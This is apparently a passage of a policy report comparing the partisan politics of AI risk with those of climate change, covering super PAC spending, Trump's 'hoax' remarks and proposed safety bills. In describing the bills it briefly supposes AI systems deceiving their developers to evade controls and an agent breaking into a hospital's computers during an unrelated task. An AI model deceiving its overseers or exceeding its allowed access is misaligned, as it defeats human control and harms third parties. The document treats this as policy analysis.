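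Public attention to AI may matter more than the size of the gap between the parties. Navigator found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Strong partisans moved apart on climate within months after the Kyoto debate filled the news. AI has already had a lot of coverage and its party gaps are still modest, which weakens the comparison. But Kyoto was a specific treaty that would have cost people money, and most voters have not yet had to take sides on a comparable AI law.

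Opinion on AI might also spread differently because distrust of scientists, which probably helped climate doubt spread among Republicans, is much stronger now than when Hansen testified. A 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison report concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue" among the public, but it found that the parties already differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

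## The AI industry's money and party ties compared with those of oil and coal

Oil and gas companies and their employees gave Republicans roughly 60% of their federal contributions in 1990 and about 90% by 2012. AI money could come to favor one party in the same way, but by December 2026 it hadn't, partly because some in the industry were spending against others.

### Technology donations before 2026

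Until recently the technology industry looked Democratic. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so the money comes from employees, executives and company committees, which collect voluntary gifts from staff and pass them on. WIRED found in October 2020 that employees of six large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, had given Joe Biden nearly 20 times as much as they had given Donald Trump. Company committees usually split their money about evenly between the parties because they wanted access to whoever won. Massoglia writes in a Brennan Center report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was once a registered Democrat who gave mostly to liberals.

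Some of the richest investors switched their support to Trump in 2024. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed him that July, citing Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency among their reasons. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump win. Amazon, Google and Meta then each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Altman personally gave the same amount. It is hard to tell whether the inauguration donations reflected political support or caution, because companies often donate to inaugurations and most of these donors had business before the government.

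Employees gave differently from their bosses. Google staff gave $274,451 to candidates in the 2026 races tracked by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, and about 93% of it went to Democrats.

The gap between managers and staff is widest at OpenAI. The company says it has given nothing to candidates or to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. But its president, Greg Brockman, is a large donor to Trump, according to *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, whose first target was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat. OpenAI staff gave Bores $50,000, according to Transformer's *OpenAI*.

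Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says the money may not be used to influence elections, but that restriction doesn't apply to its employees' own donations. Transformer's *Anthropic* counts about $780,000 from employees to seven candidates, all Democrats, and another $3.15 million to a super PAC tied to the nonprofit, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Transformer tracks only certain recipients, so its count would miss gifts to any Republicans it doesn't track.

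### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support both parties and follow the approach to regulation taken by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Leading the Future wants a single light national framework that would override stricter state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so a candidate's ads can come from a group that sounds like it belongs to the candidate's own party.

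The figures below come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two trackers that the technology writer Molly White runs at Citation Needed. The *Public First* figures run to late October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic employees ($3.15 million) |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
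| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Races | 50 | 14 |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0.8 million |

Public First spent $13.2 million supporting one Democrat, Bores. In all other races, it spent more supporting Republicans ($6.5 million) than Democrats ($2.4 million), so the two networks do not divide neatly into one Republican and one Democratic.

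The same race distorts the industry total. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Bores was running in a Democratic primary, so money spent for or against him counts as helping a Democrat. The two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Without that spending, the totals would be $28.9 million for Democrats and $28.8 million for Republicans. Smaller groups also spent on Bores, so the money spent on other races probably leaned slightly Republican.

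The Global Climate Coalition spent $8.3 million from 1994 to 2001, and the 1997 advertising campaign against Kyoto cost $13 million. Even if those sums are doubled for inflation, AI super PACs spent far more in a single election cycle. But the climate money paid mostly for lobbying and persuasion, which the AI industry also funds. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put Anthropic's lobbying spending at nearly $2 million in the second quarter, more than OpenAI's.

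The $79 million also leaves out Musk, who owns an AI developer and reportedly spent $446 million on the midterms (Steinhorn, 2026, *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing*). Few analysts would count all of that as AI money, because Musk also sells cars and rockets and has views on many other issues, but voters may.

### The Bores primary

Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on the safety of advanced AI models. In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep him out of Congress. Bores was far from being the frontrunner, and he used the attack in his campaign. In an interview for *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), he said his opponents "sound terrified" that he would stand up to them.

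More than $40 million in outside money made the district's House primary the most expensive of the cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores lost in June to another Democrat, Micah Lasher.

The race was a poor test of whether AI money can defeat a supporter of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in suggesting that the attacks helped Bores, and Public First's millions must have helped him too. Leading the Future itself later endorsed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's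 *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

### The November results

After June the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls the cryptocurrency industry's version of this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC gives modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. This rewards friends and gives the super PAC an impressive success rate.

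The table shows competitive races where at least one network spent money. The amounts come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | – | Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Davis (D) |
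| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Marques (R), in the primary | Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | – | About $270,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won six of the seven races and control of Congress. A network did well where it had backed the Democrat and badly almost everywhere else, whatever its position on AI. In Florida, the network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat, and the one that wants more safeguards supported the Republican. It's hard to imagine oil companies supporting the Democrat and environmental groups supporting the Republican in a 2026 race.

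AI came up in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". But data centers are a different issue from losing control of AI, and Republicans lost in many places where AI groups had spent nothing.

In a Kansas Senate race, according to White, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future paid for an ad that praised AI but warned that Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and similar politicians wanted to regulate it to suit themselves. AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, and their candidate lost. But the ad may matter more for polarization than larger purchases, because it presented AI regulation to Republicans as a cause of the left, much as Fox's coverage did with the Green New Deal.

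### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk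 Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case concerns military contracts and free speech more than AI risk, but it could have a wider political effect because it set a Republican administration against the AI company that talks most about safety. A Republican voter who knows only that Trump's Pentagon considers Anthropic a danger has a reason to distrust what Anthropic says about other dangers. Because its staff also donate heavily to Democrats, the company could come to look Democratic, even though the Public First network supports candidates from both parties.

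### Whether oil and coal had a similar split

Fossil-fuel companies disagreed with one another too. Arco and Unocal supported the BTU tax in 1993, and BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition. BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips later joined the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, which campaigned for cap and trade. BP and ConocoPhillips dropped out in early 2010, when the cap-and-trade bill was struggling in the Senate. None of these companies paid for a network of super PACs to elect supporters of a carbon limit.

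The closest parallel comes from natural gas. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, accepted more than $25 million from people connected with Chesapeake Energy, a gas producer, for its campaign against coal plants. Chesapeake stood to gain because gas competes with coal. The Sierra Club didn't disclose the source of the money and was embarrassed when it became public in 2012. Critics similarly accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would help its own business, though Anthropic, unlike the Sierra Club, announced its donations. A rule can also be a good idea even if a company profits from it, as DuPont did from the restrictions on CFCs.

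The two AI camps may also be closer on policy than one would guess from their spending. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger one, according to Transformer. OpenAI suggested that this bill and the laws in New York and California could become a model for federal law. The two camps might then agree on many of the rules but still fight over whether states could go further.

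### Who pays for the arguments

Conservative think tanks attacked the evidence for warming in 71% of the documents that McCright and Dunlap analyzed. The AI industry's main campaign, Leading the Future, mostly doesn't dispute the evidence of AI's risks. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, ran ads in late 2025 calling for national standards that would protect children and jobs and let American companies win. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, asked Weigel whether people would rather have the United States or China control the technology.

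Some of the funders do dispute the danger. Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. But a week earlier, Altman and Amodei had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Exxon's scientists forecast warming accurately while the company cast doubt on it in public. An AI company whose chief executive has publicly warned of the danger would find it harder to cast doubt on it now.

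Conservative think tanks are also less united on AI than they were on climate. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because it came from an adviser who represented "Big Tech". Few conservative institutes criticized a Republican president for being too close to oil companies.

Money on the other side is also hard to trace. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about three-quarters came from other donors, whom the nonprofit doesn't have to name. That share is close to the 74% of contributions that Brulle and colleagues couldn't trace in their study of groups opposing climate action.

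Much of the research on AI risk depends on a few philanthropists. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that it was also paying, through another organization, for AI advisers in congressional offices. Many of these donors and researchers belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Vlasto told Weigel that Bores was acting for that movement. Bores replied that the industry was "searching for a boogeyman".

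The charge that donors built the AI safety movement is partly fair. Without a few rich people there would be fewer researchers, fellowships and advocacy groups. But their money doesn't make the researchers wrong, any more than foundation money made climate scientists wrong, and it can't explain why most voters worry about AI. The charge could still hurt the movement politically. In 2006, Baptist Press used a funder's support for abortion rights against the evangelical climate campaign. Opponents could do the same to AI safety groups, because Moskovitz has given tens of millions of dollars to elect Democrats.

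### Comparing the two industries

A carbon limit threatens what oil and coal companies sell. Rules that require AI developers to test their models and report accidents add costs but leave the product on the market, which is probably why OpenAI and Leading the Future could come to accept some of them. The AI industry therefore has less reason to keep fighting mild rules than coal companies had to keep fighting carbon limits. But a pause in building more capable models would hurt companies that have borrowed and spent on the assumption of rapid growth, and they might resist it as hard as any coal company resisted a carbon limit.

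The AI industry's location is a reason to expect a different partisan pattern from that of climate change. Coal and oil dominate the economies of particular states, most of which now elect Republicans. The leading AI developers are headquartered in or near San Francisco, so the politicians with the most local reason to protect them are Democrats. Data centers could change this by giving rural Republican districts a stake in the industry, but so far they have also created opposition to it. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, according to Stan.

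Jobs matter in a similar way. The United States had more than 100,000 coal miners in 1990, and their union helped persuade Senator Robert Byrd to hold up acid rain controls for years. AI companies employ far fewer people, many of whom donate to candidates who want to regulate their employers. Other workers also expect AI to replace them. Senators will therefore find it hard to defend AI companies as Byrd defended miners.

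The effect of the AI industry's political division is harder to predict. With companies on both sides, the industry as a whole is less likely to become one party's ally and the other's villain. But if the split came to follow party lines, with Anthropic on the Democratic side and OpenAI's investors on the Republican one, the companies' rivalry would widen the partisan gap. The Florida race suggests this hadn't happened by November 2026, but the Pentagon dispute makes it more likely.

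AI money now favors Republicans about as much as oil and gas money did in 1990. Of the $29.4 million that Leading the Future spent supporting candidates, 64% went to Republicans. The cryptocurrency industry's spending shows how quickly that can change. Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. In 2024, crypto groups spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate races. In 2026, they spent no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election, and 74% of their money helped Republicans.

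The new Democratic majority gives AI companies a reason to shift their donations toward Democrats. But oil and gas donors stayed with the Republicans even when Democrats controlled Congress from 2007 to 2010. By then they had settled on the Republicans as their allies. AI donors' spending in 2027 and 2028 should show whether they have also settled on one party.

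## Who speaks about AI risk: politicians, media, churches and communities near data centers

Al Gore became the best-known advocate for action on climate change, which helped make it look like a Democratic cause. AI risk has no comparable spokesman. The warnings come from chief executives of AI companies, researchers who have quit those companies, and political figures as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. But in September 2026 Donald Trump called fears about AI a hoax and accused Democrats of stoking them, which was the clearest attempt so far to tie the issue to a party.

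### Bernie Sanders and the Democrats

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who twice ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, comes closest to Gore's role. On September 23, 2026, he and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" On December 1 he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

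Sanders also attacks "AI oligarchs" and wants public ownership of AI. A Republican who dislikes those views may associate AI risk with them, as many Republicans associated global warming with Gore. But Gore had been vice president and his party's nominee, while Sanders leads only its left wing, and not all other Democrats have followed him. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked in September to delay the congressional recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Meanwhile, party strategists were advising candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups, according to a Financial Times report that Futurism (2026) describes.

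Sanders relies heavily on industry insiders. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his bill, and one of them, Swante Scholz, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Climate advocates in the 1990s had no such help from scientists then working for oil companies. Insiders' testimony is harder to dismiss as left-wing opinion, so critics have questioned the insiders' motives instead.

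### Trump, David Sacks and the "hoax"

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". On September 13 Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

A day later Trump went much further and put fears about AI on the same list of hoaxes as climate change and the Russia investigation, as Basu (2026) recounts in *I am the Hoax Buster*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Republican voters could tell which side Trump was on without having an opinion about AI, because they already knew what he thought of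 the other items on the list.

David Sacks is a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who still co-chairs Trump's technology advisory board. On September 16 he blamed public concern about AI on advocacy campaigns and media coverage, which he called a "fear-mongering playbook", as Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*. He argued that new regulation was unnecessary because developers should be liable if their products cause harm. He had earlier described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

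Liability is a weak answer to this danger. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company careful about harms it could pay for, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and there might be no court left to order payment.

Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, a question Bolt (2026) reported approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. It is a fair challenge to executives who call for restraint while building faster, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. DuPont had a similar reason to want an ozone treaty that also bound its foreign competitors.

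### Republicans who disagree with Trump

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (September 18, 2026). "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us".

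Tillis was retiring, so he had little to lose. But Representatives Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually support Trump, also disagreed with the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the claim. He said the hoax was the idea that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", though he meant the idea that everyone will be. The more than a dozen Republicans who disagreed with Trump are a small share of the roughly 270 in Congress, and telling a reporter that a risk is real is politically easier than voting for a law. Far more House Republicans endorsed climate limits in a nonbinding vote in 2007 than voted for binding limits in 2009.

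In September 2025, the Missouri Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal program to evaluate advanced AI systems, two years after their first joint proposal on licensing. That same month, Hawley made a conservative argument for restraining AI that did not draw on Sanders's. He told a conservative conference that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits.)

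Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has also become a critic. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. On September 15, 2026, Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that Sanders and Bannon both thought unchecked AI was dangerous and Washington was too slow to control it. In an NPR interview the next morning, Bannon repeated his call to rein in AI development (Inskeep, 2026, *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed*).

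A Republican who distrusts Sanders can hear a similar warning from Bannon, one of the founders of Trump's movement. Such pairings don't always last. Newt Gingrich made a climate advertisement with Nancy Pelosi and repudiated it three years later, while running for president. Bannon holds no office and isn't running for one, so he is freer to disagree but has less power to change a law.

Republicans in office have struggled to regulate AI when the White House opposed them. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that the administration told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed an AI safety bill in their state. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis failed to get his AI "bill of rights" passed.

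### Conservative media

Conservative outlets and hosts disagree with each other about AI risk more than they did about climate change by 2008, when most of Fox's prime-time coverage of global warming was dismissive. There seems to be no similar count of AI coverage, so we can't say what a typical Fox viewer or talk radio listener hears about AI risk.

Several outlets have carried Sacks's views. In June 2026 Fox Business reported his warning that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose its lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with other technology investors, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election, according to Basu.

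Steve Bannon warns about the dangers of AI on his show, *War Room*. So does the talk radio host Glenn Beck, who also signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. By contrast, few conservative hosts told their audiences that the danger from climate change was real.

Some people hear about AI from podcasts that aren't clearly aligned with a political party. *Why They Disagree* (2026), by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. Of 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's survival, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and 16 were neutral. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it, and rarely about current facts.

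In the 1990s, conservative think tanks mostly attacked the evidence that the world was already warming. Temperature measurements eventually made that position hard to defend. A forecast about AI can stay in dispute until it is too late to act on, and in the meantime most people will have to decide whom to trust.

### Whether party endorsements change opinions on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how people's support for a policy on AI risk changes when they are told that a party or politician backs it.

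DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a misconception about economic policy with ChatGPT. When people first read a short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party, the conversation changed their views 28% less than it otherwise would have. Party cues can evidently affect how far people trust an AI product, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would affect support for a safety law.

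*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) described deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates and asked people whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. In one group of 1,477 people, who mostly liked the Republican Party, 41% said yes. The experiment did not vary which party wanted to restrict AI.

Polls give some hints about Trump's influence. In May 2026, ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told 750 Republican voters in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI systems before their release. About three-quarters supported the plan. ARI mentioned Trump to all of them instead of leaving his name out for half as a comparison, so there is no way to know how many would have supported the plan anyway.

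The *Trump and AI* survey began the day after Trump's "hoax" posts. Most Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation, but only 28% thought Trump did. While 77% approved of his performance as president, far fewer approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. Most Republicans had evidently not adopted his position immediately. Many may not have heard about the posts yet, and partisan cues on climate change took years to have their full effect.

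There are also signs of a slower influence. In a daily survey of support for AI development, Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, the month after they won the presidency and Congress. *Support for AI Development* (2024) suggests that people may be more willing to favour a powerful new technology when their party is in power. If so, the gap should shrink somewhat now that Democrats have won Congress. In May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, and Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's enthusiasm might be reassuring some Republicans.

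### Churches

Religious leaders have spoken about AI for years, mostly in relation to human dignity, work and weapons. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' policy office published a statement of principles on AI, which dozens of evangelical leaders signed. The office's president at the time, Russell Moore, had testified in 2007 against mixing scripture with climate policy. The statement described AI as a tool for which people remain responsible, and said no machine could replace God as the creator of life. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution asking government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care.

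Two evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, addressed AI risk in a letter to him in May 2025. They welcomed AI that could cure diseases but opposed building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

The Vatican said in its January 2025 document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, that the possibility of an "existential risk" from AI weapons deserved serious attention. That May, the new pope, Leo XIV, said he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope thought AI posed a similar challenge. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the same statement on superintelligence as Bannon and Beck.

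These are statements and letters, and there is little sign of religious opposition organized on the scale of a political campaign. The Evangelical Climate Initiative of 2006 also had impressive signatories, but few churchgoers would fight for it. Catholics don't seem especially worried about AI. In April 2026, 52% of Catholic voters viewed it favorably, while 54% of all voters viewed it unfavorably, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026).

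The religious argument may be easier to make to conservatives than creation care was. Calvin Beisner told evangelicals that environmentalism was a rival faith. With AI, that charge fits the people building the technology better than the people warning about it, because some of the builders talk about creating a superhuman mind. No obvious counterpart to Beisner's Cornwall Alliance works full-time to persuade churches that the danger from AI is imaginary. But many religious conservatives care more about children and families than about losing control of AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, began its polling on AI with a survey about AI romance, and later found strong opposition in both parties to overriding state AI laws.

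### Communities near data centers

Data centers house the computers AI runs on. Neighbors complain that the centers raise electricity bills, use scarce water and bring few permanent jobs. Most planned centers are in rural areas, which tend to vote Republican.

In November 2026 the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures by CNBC's count and 46 of 47 by Giella's. The counts probably differ because they include different measures. Polls also show opposition in both parties. The first row below comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), and the others come from an AP-NORC poll that Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) describe in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

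| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area (February–March) | 57% | 38% |
| Very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment (July) | about two-thirds | about 40% |
| Would require data centers to use clean energy (July) | about 80% | 56% |

Even among Republicans, more people opposed a local data center than the 28% who supported one. In the July poll, most Republicans and most Democrats wanted to limit how many data centers companies can build.

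Concern about AI's environmental impact is more partisan. The share of adults who were highly concerned about it rose from 41% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, and AP-NORC found that Democrats drove much of the increase. Among Democrats, the share rose from about half to two-thirds. If Democrats make up about 45% of adults, their increase accounts for roughly 7 of the 12 points. A campaign against data centers can therefore appeal to both parties more easily if it stresses water and electricity bills rather than carbon emissions.

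Former Tea Party activists are trying to organize Republicans on AI. Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party figure, chairs Humans First, which holds protests against data centers and wants an "America First AI policy". Its spokesman, Chris Barron, told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*. Conservative media and rich donors helped the Tea Party fight cap and trade in 2009, but conservative outlets have disavowed Humans First. Critics call it a front for the left, partly because liberals with anti-Trump signs came to its protests. Sources familiar with the administration told Axios that the group had no influence in the White House.

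The White House has also started to present the dispute as partisan. After Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, made New York the first state to pause data center construction, a White House official said Democrats wanted to "stifle innovation" and weaken the country against China.

Opposition to data centers is different from concern about AI risk, though the two are easy to confuse. If a company paid for its own power plant, recycled its water and built 50 miles from the nearest town, most of the neighbors' complaints would disappear, but the AI trained there would be just as dangerous. Someone who fears losing control of AI might accept a data center next door if the government could inspect what the company ran in it.

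Advocates have an incentive to blur the difference between opposition to data centers and concern about catastrophic AI risk. In his December speech, Sanders cited the ballot results as "an unmistakable message" to Congress while calling for a ban on superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, that voters had rejected "Big Tech", then urged both parties to address catastrophic risk. But the ballot measures were about local construction, and a county's voters can overwhelmingly reject a data center without having any view on whether someone should build superintelligence elsewhere.

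## The remedies proposed for AI risk and what they are combined with

On September 29, 2026, two weeks after calling fears about AI a hoax, Donald Trump signed an agreement with six companies on controlling AI's dangers. The companies made voluntary promises about safety checks. Some members of Congress want to make such checks mandatory, and a few want the government to slow or stop AI development. As with climate, Republicans may accept some remedies much more readily than others.

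### How each remedy would work

The mildest remedy is disclosure. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the biggest developers would publish a safety plan, report on each new model they release, and tell the government about serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The bill covered risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

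Under the July bill, an outside auditor would confirm each year that a developer was following its own safety plan. Because a developer could fully comply with a weak plan, the largest developers would also need a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $5 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such chances that precisely, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

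In pre-release testing, evaluators examine the model itself before the public can use it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, because a company could lose control of a model it had never released.

After testing, a company can still release its model unless the government steps in. Under an approval system, the company has to wait for permission, as drug companies do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a system for advanced models.

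The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while working on an unrelated task, the hospital could sue the developer.

Proposals to limit the pace of AI development are newer. The SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into developing them. For example, the center might cap the computing power for a company's next model at twice the amount used for its last. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

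A pause would stop companies from developing more capable models for a fixed time or until they met some condition. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI. The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act were much narrower. The commerce secretary could suspend one company's model for 45 days, or for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding of imminent danger.

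### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Trump signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also set January dates for reviews by their boards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

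Companies have promised to meet these deadlines, but no law requires them to. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the Accord binding. But Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Bill Clinton's 1993 climate plan was also voluntary.

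The table compares the Accord with the three main bills as they stood in early December.

| | Accord | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trump and six companies | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Status | Voluntary, signed September 29 | Not passed | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft, December 2 |
| Who checks the models | Company teams and outside auditors | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators |
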